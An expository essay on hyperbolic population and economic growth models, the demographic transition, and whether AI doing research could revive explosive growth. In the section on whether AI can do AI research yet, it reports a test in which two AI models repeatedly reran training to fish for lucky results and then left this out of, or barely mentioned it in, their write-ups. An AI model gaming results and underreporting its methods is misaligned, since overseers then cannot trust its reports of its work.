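In a second scenario, people build an economy that stays in balance with the Earth. Johansen and Sornette saw signs of this in the 1990s, when wind power grew by 26 percent a year and solar power by 17 percent, against less than 2 percent for coal and oil. They thought such an economy might require a large transfer of resources from rich countries to poor ones. They also hoped for a society that values knowledge and art above material wealth, since sharing an idea does not use it up.

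This last hope conflicts with their model, in which more knowledge leads to more output and more capital. A society that devoted itself to knowledge would grow faster unless it also chose to produce less, and the model includes no such choice. Kapitza avoids the problem by assuming that the link between knowledge and population growth breaks during the transition. He expects a stable population with more old people than young, in which development either stagnates or continues as improvement in the quality of life. He also expects smaller armies, since there will be fewer young people to conscript.

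One part of the second scenario, an end to population growth, now seems likely. In 1993, representatives of the world's scientific academies called for growth to end within their children's lifetime. The UN Population Division expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s, when a child born in 1993 would be a little over 90. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent probability of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. A steady population would not by itself produce an ecological economy, because consumption per person can keep rising.

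In the third scenario, people settle other planets and growth speeds up again. Johansen and Sornette thought this might lead to another singularity, probably centuries from now. It would require much faster spacecraft and ways to protect the human body in space. But if settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, new territory alone couldn't sustain even exponential growth. The volume they can reach after t years is proportional to t³, so it grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century and 1 percent after three centuries.

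Zhang and colleagues describe a similar choice, which they take from Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett's hypothesis that growing civilisations tend to burn out. A civilisation can expand into space or learn to maintain itself without constant growth. Zhang and colleagues doubt that expansion would be fast enough, because the civilisation could first run into waste heat and other limits at home.

### How wide can the transition be?

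If rounding can begin at any time and take any shape, no population figure could contradict the theory. For example, Kobelev and Nugaeva add one number to Kapitza's equation to represent everything that helps or harms population growth. When it is zero, the population levels off at 14 billion. When it is −1, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2007 and falls to 1.5 billion by 2107. When it is +1, the population grows without limit and reaches 150 billion by the year 3000. Since they don't measure this number, their equation is compatible with almost any future.

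Yakovenko's formula is easier to test, because τ determines both when growth peaks and how fast it is at the peak. The growth rate on his curve is

(t_c − t)/((t_c − t)² + τ²),

which reaches a maximum of 1/(2τ) exactly τ years before t_c. The actual maximum of 2.1 percent implies a τ of 24 years. The actual date of the maximum, about 1970, implies 60 years if t_c is 2030. Yakovenko's fit to the population totals gives 32. A correct formula would give roughly the same τ each time.

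The same kind of rounding can test Johansen and Sornette's claim about 1970. With their exponent p of 1.35, the smoothed curve is

L = b/((t_c − t)² + τ²)^(p/2),

where b is a constant, and growth again peaks τ years before t_c. A peak in 1970 and a singularity in 2052 therefore require a τ of 82 years. But then, with the other constants unchanged, the smoothed population in 1960 would have been a third below the power law. The real population was still close to the power law at that time. To stay within 10 percent of it in 1960, τ can be at most about 40 years.

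τ also has a lower limit of about 14 years. The fastest growth on this curve is p/(2τ), so a smaller τ would push growth above the 5 percent a year that births allow. A τ between roughly 14 and 40 years would therefore be compatible with a rounded singularity in 2052. The peak in 1970 implies a τ of 82 years, which is far outside that range and counts against such a singularity.

Johansen and Sornette could reply that their curve also has a wave. Without the wave, their power law gives growth of only 1.6 percent in 1970, and friction can't raise this to the actual 2.1 percent. The wave could raise it to about 2.2 percent. But then the wave helps determine when growth peaked, so the 80 years between the peak and 2052 no longer measure the width of the transition.

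An estimate of τ from something other than the population curve would be better, since anyone can refit the constants afterwards. Kapitza and Yakovenko both appeal to the human lifespan, but Kapitza compares it with τ and Yakovenko with 2τ. A lifespan of 64 years could therefore justify a τ of either 64 or 32 years.

Yakovenko's predicted date for the population peak will soon provide another test. He writes that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history and would not change his main findings. But 20 years is almost two thirds of his τ, and enough to change the predicted population by more than a billion. If the population peaks in the mid-2080s, as the UN expects, that will be about 55 years after his date, by which time his formula predicts a fall to half the maximum.

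## Why did population growth slow, and what does that do to the coupled model?

The smoothed curves describe how population growth slowed, but not why people began to have fewer children. Demographers explain the slowdown by the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and birth rates follow, usually decades later. The population grows unusually fast in between, and much of the world was at that stage in the 1960s.

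### Fewer births, not more deaths

A shortage of food or land would have slowed population growth mainly by raising the death rate. According to the Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), the world had 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025. Death rates more than halved over the same period, so the fall in births accounts for the whole slowdown. Birth rates also fell earliest in richer countries, which supports Kapitza's view that scarcity was not the cause. According to Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), women in those countries went from having five children on average to four, three, two and now fewer than two.

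Korotayev and Malkov point out that birth rates in very poor countries can rise at first as people get richer. A woman who lives to 40 can have more children than one who dies at 20, and a mother who can buy substitutes for breast milk may have her next child sooner. At higher incomes, schooling for women, social security and contraception lower birth rates. Above about $3,700 per person, the correlation between world income and population growth is −0.95.

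That number is less impressive than it sounds, because both series have followed a steady trend since about 1970. Graber (2008) warns in *Review Essay*, a review of three books by Korotayev, Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, that regressing one trending series on another exaggerates the fit. Comparing countries in a single year avoids this problem. Among countries above roughly $3,000 per person, the richer ones had fewer births and slower growth in both 1975 and 2001.

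The economist Oded Galor and others explain the reversal with unified growth theory. When people are very poor, they spend extra income on having more children, as Malthus thought. As technology advances, educated workers earn more, so parents start paying for schooling. A couple that spends a quarter of its income on children can raise five if each costs 5 percent of income, but only two if schooling raises the cost to 12.5 percent. Better child survival also reduces births, because parents no longer need to have five or six children to be confident that two will grow up.

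In this theory, the technical progress that once sped up population growth eventually slows it, but part of the evidence is disputed. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found no sign that lower birth rates raised productivity through more schooling. This counts against the idea that having fewer children leads parents and schools to invest more in each, but it doesn't test whether the rising value of schooling led parents to have fewer children.

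### Literacy and the end of the hyperbola

Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina added education to their equations for population L and surplus income per head S. With E as the share of people who can read, the model is

dL/dt = a·S·L·(1 − E),

dS/dt = b·S·L,

dE/dt = c·S·E·(1 − E).

When hardly anyone can read, 1 − E is close to 1 and population grows hyperbolically, as before. Growth stops once nearly everyone can read, however large the surplus is, so the hyperbolic growth ends without any outside limit. In Graber's account of the argument, population could reach its fastest growth only in a fairly developed economy, which needed literate workers, and literate women have fewer children.

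Postnikov (2015), in *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model*, reduced the three equations to a single one for population. Dividing the first by the third gives

dL/dE = (a/c)·L/E,

so E is proportional to L^(c/a). If L_max is the population at which everyone can read, then

E = (L/L_max)^(c/a).

We can also write surplus as a function of L, so the population equation has no other variable. This equation reduces to the L² law when L is far below L_max, and growth stops near L_max.

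With the original simulations' value of a/c = 1.32, a population of 8.3 billion and adult literacy of about 87 percent, L_max is 10 billion, close to the United Nations' projected peak. But the timing is wrong. In Postnikov's equation, the growth rate peaks when population is 63 percent of L_max, if surplus and population start in the proportion that hyperbolic growth requires. Golosovsky puts the actual peak in 1962, when there were roughly 3 billion people. That would make L_max about 5 billion, a level the world reached in 1987.

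The model also fails on income. In its second equation, surplus per head grows at the rate bL, which never falls. Golosovsky shows that the real rate peaked at about 4 percent a year, when the population was roughly 3 billion, and then declined. For a population of 8.3 billion, the model predicts surplus growth of 11 percent a year. Literacy probably stands in for several changes that did not all move together. The model shows that a population can stop following a hyperbola without reaching a physical limit, but the particular ceiling it predicts is not very reliable.

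### Is this a rival to the physicists' account?

Kapitza's smoothed curve can also be written as a growth law that depends only on population:

dL/dt = (C/τ²)·sin²(τL/C).

For small L this is L²/C, and growth stops at L = πC/τ. The literacy model has the same general form, with L² growth at first and a ceiling later. The two accounts are compatible if we read Kapitza's equation as describing the total and the demographic transition as explaining it. Golosovsky also criticizes Kapitza's equation for leaving the causes of the peak and the ceiling obscure. Falling fertility fits Johansen and Sornette's idea of friction, since it was negligible for most of history and became decisive as growth accelerated.

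The accounts differ on when growth should slow. If the world's finite size slows growth, the timing should depend on how close the whole world is to the critical date. Demographers instead expect each country to slow down when its own incomes, schooling and child survival have risen far enough. The evidence favours the demographers. French families were already getting smaller around 1800, while world population growth was still accelerating, and many African countries still have high birth rates more than fifty years after the world's growth rate peaked.

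In a third account, Golosovsky suggests that population and income growth turned at the same time in the 1960s because the world went through a phase transition, in which a new property appears. In the literacy model, the forces raising and lowering growth are both present throughout, and one gradually overtakes the other. He thinks the turn was too sharp for that. He suggests the new property was global integration, and notes that the share of Europeans living in the European Union or its predecessors began to rise in the same period. This is weak evidence, because that share depends on when governments signed treaties. A more ordinary explanation for the sharp turn is that the Chinese famine of 1959–61 lowered world growth just before the peak, and the rebound in births raised it just after.

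### Changing the population equation

Johansen and Sornette's assumption that population grows in proportion to capital stopped being reasonable once richer people began having fewer children. Suppose instead that population grows at a constant rate n, whatever happens to the economy:

dL/dt = nL.

The equations for output, saving and research stay the same. Write g_A and g_K for the growth rates of knowledge and capital. The research equation gives

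g_A = constant × K^β·L^γ·A^(θ−1).

This rate can stay constant only if the changes on the right cancel out:

β·g_K + γ·n = (1 − θ)·g_A.

Capital grows at a rate proportional to Y/K. With the Cobb–Douglas function, that ratio is constant only if

g_K = g_A + n.

Putting this into the line above gives

g_A = (β + γ)·n/(1 − θ − β).

When θ + β is below 1 and n is positive, the economy settles to this rate, and income per head grows at the same rate as knowledge. For example, with θ = 0.5, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, population growth of 1 percent a year gives knowledge growth of 1.7 percent a year. If n is zero, long-run growth is also zero.

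If the population stops growing, knowledge in the model still increases without limit, but more and more slowly. With the same exponents and α = 1/3, it eventually grows as t^4.3. Its growth rate would take about 220 years to fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and another 430 to fall to 0.5 percent.

| Population | θ + β below 1 | θ + β above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to capital | Singularity | Singularity |
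| Grows at a constant rate | Steady growth | Singularity |
| Constant | Growth slows towards zero | Singularity |

(The top row assumes that θ is below 2 − α, as before.) The same research equation can produce an explosion, steady growth or stagnation. Once population no longer depends on capital, a singularity requires θ + β > 1, so the sizes of these exponents matter far more than in the original model.

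### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Early models of research-driven growth set θ at 1, as Kremer's simplest model does, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of technology. But while the number of researchers has risen enormously, American income per person has grown at a fairly stable 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021).

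In 1995 Jones proposed a theory that economists call semi-endogenous growth. Leaving out capital, it sets θ below 1, which gives

g_A = γ·n/(1 − θ).

Growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth. A subsidy for research would make people permanently richer without permanently raising the growth rate. Jones also allows γ to be below 1 because, as Ord notes, researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work.

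One can estimate θ from the growth rates of technology and research effort. If technology improves at a constant rate while research effort grows, then 1 − θ equals γ times the growth rate of research effort divided by that of technology. For example, if effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 1.33 percent and γ is 1, then 1 − θ is 3 and θ is −2.

The economist Nicholas Bloom led a team, including Jones, that published such estimates in 2020. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones gives the team's estimates across a range of cases as θ ≈ −2 if γ is 1, or −1 if γ is 3/4.

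With θ at −2, a singularity without population feedback would require β to exceed 3. Doubling laboratory equipment alone would then have to produce more than eight times as many discoveries, which is hard to believe. These estimates do not give β separately, because they combine people and equipment into one measure of research effort, but they make θ + β above 1 look very unlikely for research done by people.

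Some economists argued that more researchers did not produce faster growth because a growing economy makes more products, so each product may get no more researchers than before. Bloom's team responded by following individual products and technologies, and found that research productivity fell there too. A more persistent problem is that nobody can count ideas directly, so the estimates measure technology by its results, such as chip density, crop yields or productivity. Anything else that holds productivity back will therefore make ideas look harder to find than they are.

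Kremer's much higher estimate, θ = 0.4 with γ = 1.2, implies that technology grows twice as fast as population, while Bloom's implies that it grows only about a third as fast. The estimates differ mainly because Kremer compared technology with population, whereas Bloom's team compared it with research effort, which grew much faster than population because a rising share of people worked in research. That share can't rise forever. If it stopped rising and population kept growing at 0.9 percent a year, Bloom's estimates would eventually give technology growth of only about 0.3 percent a year.

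Bloom's estimates also matter for explaining past hyperbolic population growth. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of population scales as L^(γ − q(1−θ)), where q is land's share of output. With γ = 1, θ = −2 and q = 1/3, the exponent is zero and population grows exponentially. With q = 1/4, it is 0.25, which is enough for a singularity. If ideas were as hard to find in the past as Bloom's team estimates, the Malthusian model would be close to the boundary between exponential and hyperbolic growth, though modern laboratories may be a poor guide to how medieval farmers made improvements.

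### A shrinking population

The formula for steady growth breaks down when n is negative, because it would have knowledge shrinking, whereas in the research equation knowledge can only grow or stand still. Jones worked out what happens instead. Suppose population falls at a constant rate η, and output is simply A·L. Starting from a growth rate g, income per head rises towards a final level of

[1 + (1 − θ)·g/(γ·η)]^(1/(1−θ))

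times its initial level. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the last, and the sum of all future research is finite. Jones calls the result the Empty Planet, in which living standards level off while the population gradually disappears.

The table starts from growth of 1 percent a year. The years show how long technology takes to get halfway to its final level.

| Exponents | Final income, population falling 1% a year | Years to halfway | Final income, population falling 0.5% a year | Years to halfway |
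|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −2, γ = 1 | 1.6 times | 49 | 1.9 times | 86 |
| θ = −1, γ = 3/4 | 1.9 times | 73 | 2.5 times | 133 |
| θ = 1, γ = 1 | 2.7 times | 97 | 7.4 times | 252 |

Jones gives the longer times alongside his example of a 1 percent decline, but they match a decline of 0.5 percent. When θ is 1, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, but a shrinking number cannot.

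A falling population can also prevent a singularity. When θ is above 1, the same equation reaches a singularity only if (θ − 1)·g is greater than γ·η. With θ = 1.2, γ = 1 and technology growing at 1 percent a year, a population decline of more than 0.2 percent a year prevents one.

Johansen and Sornette's version of the model would overstate growth in income per head when population falls, because its capital never wears out. Each remaining person would have more and more capital, so income per head would keep rising at αη, or about 0.33 percent a year if α is a third and population falls by 1 percent a year. Jones objects to earlier models that also leave out depreciation. Capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, much faster than populations decline, so it shrinks along with the number of people who use it.

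Jones then lets parents choose how many children to have. They don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this by subsidising births, and population and income would then grow for ever. But if it waits too long, there are so few people relative to existing knowledge that an extra child's ideas add almost nothing, and the population shrinks even under the best policy. In his example this happens when productivity growth falls below about 0.1 percent a year. The threshold depends on what he assumes about people's preferences, but delay does harm in his model that it wouldn't do if population only stopped growing.

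He does not offer this as a forecast. For example, groups with large families could come to make up most of the population. He mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. But if societies forget what they know, as the Tasmanians did, income would fall instead of levelling off.

### Can better education make up for fewer people?

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides responding to Jones, Kortum (2022) asks whether population size is the key to technological progress. *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?* (Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira, 2022) replaces the number of people in the research equation with total human capital, which is the number of people multiplied by their average skill. If average skill rises faster than population falls, research never stops.

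In their simplest version, total human capital grows at the same rate however fast the population shrinks. This amounts to assuming that the survivors gain all the skills that would otherwise be lost. Their more realistic version keeps only part of that gain, which they attribute to smaller school classes. Let h be the rate at which skills would grow in a constant population, and let e, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the class-size effect. Technology then levels off if population falls faster than

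h/(1 − e).

With h at 0.5 percent a year and e at 0.1, the threshold is a decline of 0.56 percent a year. Studies find that smaller classes help only slightly, so e is probably small. When Boikos and colleagues put plausible numbers into this version, technology leveled off in the very long run, but income per head kept rising because people became ever more skilled.

This only moves the problem from the number of people to the skill of each person. Nobody can spend more than a lifetime at school, so skill per person can grow without limit only if teaching keeps getting better. The argument is more convincing over a few generations. *R&D-based Growth in the Post-modern Era* uses the trade-off between the number of children and their schooling to argue that medium-run growth prospects are much better than conventional research models imply. Tajiri and Nakamura (2023) also find that income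 per head keeps growing as population falls, in a model with both physical capital and skills.

The evidence since 1950 is more encouraging than Jones's theory. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, across countries, a birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 22 percent more output per working-age adult 40 years later, and 29 percent more after 60 years. Total output was no lower. They think a scarcity of young workers leads firms to invent and adopt labour-saving machines. Countries with lower birth rates moved towards high-tech exports, and American regions with lower birth rates produced a larger share of labour-saving patents.

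Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of age from that of population size. Military deaths were mainly of young men, and countries with more military deaths later had higher output per head. Output per head was lower in countries with more civilian deaths, which reduced the population without changing its age structure much. The second finding is compatible with Jones's view that the number of people matters, but bombing and occupation also did a great deal of other damage that could have lowered output.

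None of this directly tests what happens when the whole world has fewer people. A country with few births can still use inventions made elsewhere, and the world's population more than tripled between 1950 and 2025. The labour-saving response could raise productivity for decades while a shrinking number of researchers gradually produced fewer new ideas.

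## Could AI take the place of population in the feedback?

In the coupled model, growth accelerated because higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The link from output to population broke when richer people began having fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report on AI and economic growth that machines able to do research would restore the feedback, because a company can buy machines with its earnings without waiting the twenty years it takes people to grow up. As *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises his argument, more ideas used to lead to more people, and in future could lead to more AI systems, which would also produce more ideas.

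AI could take the place of population in the feedback in two ways. It could improve AI software on existing computers, or it could do every kind of work while the economy spends part of its output on building more AI. The equations give a different condition for each.

### Better software on the same computers

Suppose that AI can already do everything a human AI researcher does. Write H for the amount of computing hardware that runs these artificial researchers, and let A measure the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much work. Research labour is then

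L = H·A.

Ord puts this into the research equation. Leaving out capital, it becomes

dA/dt = B·L^γ·A^θ = B·H^γ·A^(θ+γ).

Better software now helps in two ways, as knowledge to build on and as a larger workforce. By the convergence test, A becomes infinite at a finite date if

θ + γ > 1,

even if nobody adds a single computer. The time left is 1/[(θ + γ − 1)·g], where g is the growth rate of A when AI takes over the research.

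The software of AI models is improving far faster than technology in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms triple the efficiency of models each year. At that starting pace, the singularity is four and a half years away if θ + γ is 1.2, and 18 years away if it is 1.05. If it is 0.8, there is no singularity, and A eventually grows as the fifth power of time.

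Bloom's estimates for the whole economy, θ = −2 with γ = 1, give a sum of −1, which falls far short of the condition above. But software may be different, and it can be tested separately. When the formula behind Bloom's estimates of θ is substituted into the condition, γ cancels, and the condition becomes that efficiency must grow faster, in percentage terms, than the research effort behind it. If efficiency triples each year, the condition holds when effort doubles each year but fails when effort quadruples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also expresses its conditions as ratios of observable growth rates.

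The rule's reliability depends on how well effort is measured, and counting researchers may give a different answer from counting the computers on which they run experiments.

Another problem with the equation L = H·A is that it treats many poor researchers as equal to a few good ones. *Efficiency vs Capability* points out that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Ord accepts that the equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, but regards it as a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. His bound holds only once AI can do all the research tasks, since until then extra copies still can't do the missing ones.

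### Buying workers with output

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, analyse an economy in which AI can do all work. Workers are then a kind of capital, so output depends only on technology and the capital stock:

Y = A·K^b.

The number b measures what happens when the economy copies everything it can copy. If b is 1, twice as many factories, computers and AI workers produce twice as much. If b is less than 1, something that nobody can copy, such as land, holds output back. The economy also spends a fixed share of its output on research, so γ is now the exponent on all research spending. Growth is hyperbolic if

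b + γ/(1 − θ) > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom's estimates to set the second term at 0.32, so b only has to exceed 0.68. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing a singularity, as long as the economy can keep adding researchers. When b is 1, any positive γ is enough. Johansen and Sornette got this result by assuming that L is proportional to K. That assumption described people badly, but it would suit AI workers, which are themselves capital.

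The condition does not determine when the singularity would come. The values in the table are for θ = −2 and γ = 1, without wear and tear. The exponent of output comes from matching powers, as for the earlier models.

| b | Exponent of output | Years left if output grows 3% a year | Years left if it grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 133 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 | 283 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 1,033 | 103 |

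At today's growth rates, a singularity of this kind would be more than a century away even in the most favourable case. For one to occur by 2050, AI would first have to raise growth sharply.

Erdil and Besiroglu have a separate argument for such a jump, in which technology stands still. Labour accounts for 70 percent of production, and the economy can buy AI workers at a fixed price. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if a worker costs less than

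$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate the price, they assume that software will become as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 operations a second. Hardware for that costs roughly $15,000, so saving 20 percent of output would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many operations the brain performs. If the number is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire output. Growth in this version is also exponential, so it has no critical date.

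Economists usually call growth of 30 percent a year "explosive". Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation is about as likely as not to bring such growth by the end of the century. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if AI becomes advanced enough. Nobody has observed an economy like this, so these estimates are judgements about how far to trust the models. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

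The 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues combines the two mechanisms. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of other research leads to a singularity within six years.

### Each round has to take less time

All of these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In reality, an AI system has to design its successor, and somebody has to train and install the successor before it can start work. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends largely on it.

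If each round adds a finite amount, only infinitely many rounds can produce an infinite result. For a singularity, all of them must happen before some date, so the rounds must get shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite. The gain per round can stay constant or even shrink, as long as the gains add up without limit.

Suppose each round doubles A and the first takes two years. In the first column of results below, every round takes two years. In the second, each round takes half as long as the one before, as in a model that Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, published in 1985. These rounds last 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, which add up to four years. In the last column, the rounds shorten in the same way but never take less than three months.

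| Years elapsed | Fixed rounds | Halving rounds | Halving, minimum three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 3 | 2× | 4× | 4× |
| 3.75 | 2× | 16× | 16× |
| 4 | 4× | infinite | 32× |
| 5 | 4× | none | 512× |
| 6 | 8× | none | 8,192× |

The last two columns are indistinguishable for nearly four years. After that, the curve with a minimum settles into exponential growth of 16-fold per year and has no singularity.

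If rounds have a fixed length, larger gains per round can't produce a singularity. Even if each two-year round squared the improvement of the last, A would grow as a double exponential and still be finite on every date. Rounds that shorten too slowly don't produce a singularity either. If they last 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, a thousand of them take 15 years and a million take 29, and the total keeps rising without limit. Growth would still be very fast, since A would have doubled a thousand times in the first 15 years. Ord makes a similar point that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

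By the same reasoning, human population could never have reached its singularity, because people take about as long to grow up in a large population as in a small one.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times in AI can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but these are a small part of the system, so the gains would soon run out. He finds it plausible that automation would first shorten generation times, making growth superexponential, and that growth would then become exponential at a much higher rate before levelling off as the software approached some limit.

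*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 50 percent chance that better software could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. The loops most likely to keep accelerating are thus the ones that involve factories and take longest to complete. Accelerating progress is also a weaker outcome than a singularity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two, and uses the term "intelligence explosion" only when capabilities become infinite in finite time.

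### What could hold the whole process back?

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that AI could cause a singularity by automating research, but also that a few stubborn tasks could prevent one. The idea goes back to William Baumol, who noticed that sectors with little technical progress take up a growing share of the economy. In an extreme case, research consists of steps that must follow one another. If AI does a fraction f of the steps and does them v times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

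1/(1 − f + f/v).

With 90 percent of the steps automated and AI 100 times as fast, the speed-up is about 9. Infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 10. Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a general model on the same three quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the result.

The usual reply is that the share won't stay at 90 percent. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. To preserve a singularity, the share left to people would have to reach zero by a definite date, perhaps because better AI speeds up automation itself. If that share only halves every year, the largest possible speed-up doubles every year, and growth is superexponential but has no critical date.

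Experiments are a harder bottleneck to remove. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, along with training data, as a possible limit on software progress. In the research equation, this computing power is capital, with exponent β. If θ = 0.2, γ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 but the hardware is fixed, only θ and γ count. They sum to 0.8, so there is no singularity.

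But better software may also let the same hardware run more experiments. Then A multiplies the hardware in both places, and the relevant sum is θ + γ + β, or 1.2, which gives a singularity. So the disagreement depends on whether experiments on small models teach researchers enough about large ones. Carollo and colleagues describe AI companies as testing new methods in many small training runs and using the successful ones in the final large run, which supports the more explosive version. However, the companies still do the large runs, which take time.

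Energy limits how many AI workers can be bought more than it limits how much their software can improve. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. He projects 183 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States by 2032. Building this capacity, along with projects that finish later, would take an average of 3.6 percent of the country's output each year. Running continuously, the new capacity would use 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of what the United States generates today. He considers power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips.

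Erdil and Besiroglu answer that people who invoke physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. An economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes 14 times as large in a decade, and it isn't obvious that energy would prevent such growth. This is a good defence of explosive growth but not of a singularity, because any limit on energy would eventually prevent one. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously, though they doubt that governments could hold AI back for long without lasting worldwide cooperation.

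### Can AI do AI research yet?

The models begin at the point where AI can do the research by itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how close that point is. It asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training an AI model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

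Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

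The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Astra achieved the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

This is a single task, and AI companies have released stronger models since. But Epoch AI also gave six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

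AI has done much better where people can check the answer. OpenAI's models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and Carollo and colleagues cite this as an example of AI speeding up research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same distinction from two case studies. If it is right, the tasks that remain hard for AI are those where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and these include much of AI research.

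### Is AI progress accelerating?

A feedback could already be operating while people still do part of the research. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict unseen computer code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. This measure is called loss, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

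The change is large, but its cause is unclear. A forum writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A long stall followed by a rapid catch-up would produce the same pattern without any help from AI. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

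Loss is a poor guide to a singularity because it can't fall below zero, so it can't fall at an ever-increasing rate for long. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code.

Broader measures show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two capability indices do not show the break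 that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR suggested as an explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Training models to reason could explain both speedups, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have contributed much to OpenAI's. A few separate jumps can look like one smooth acceleration, as with the industrial revolution.

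The most direct evidence is inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret even that evidence.

### The effect on output

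The wider feedback requires output to pay for more AI and AI to raise output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Only part of this pays for research, since the same computers also serve customers. Spending also can't grow faster than the economy for long. If output stayed the same, five more doublings would raise spending to 80 percent of GDP, and a sixth would push it above 100 percent.

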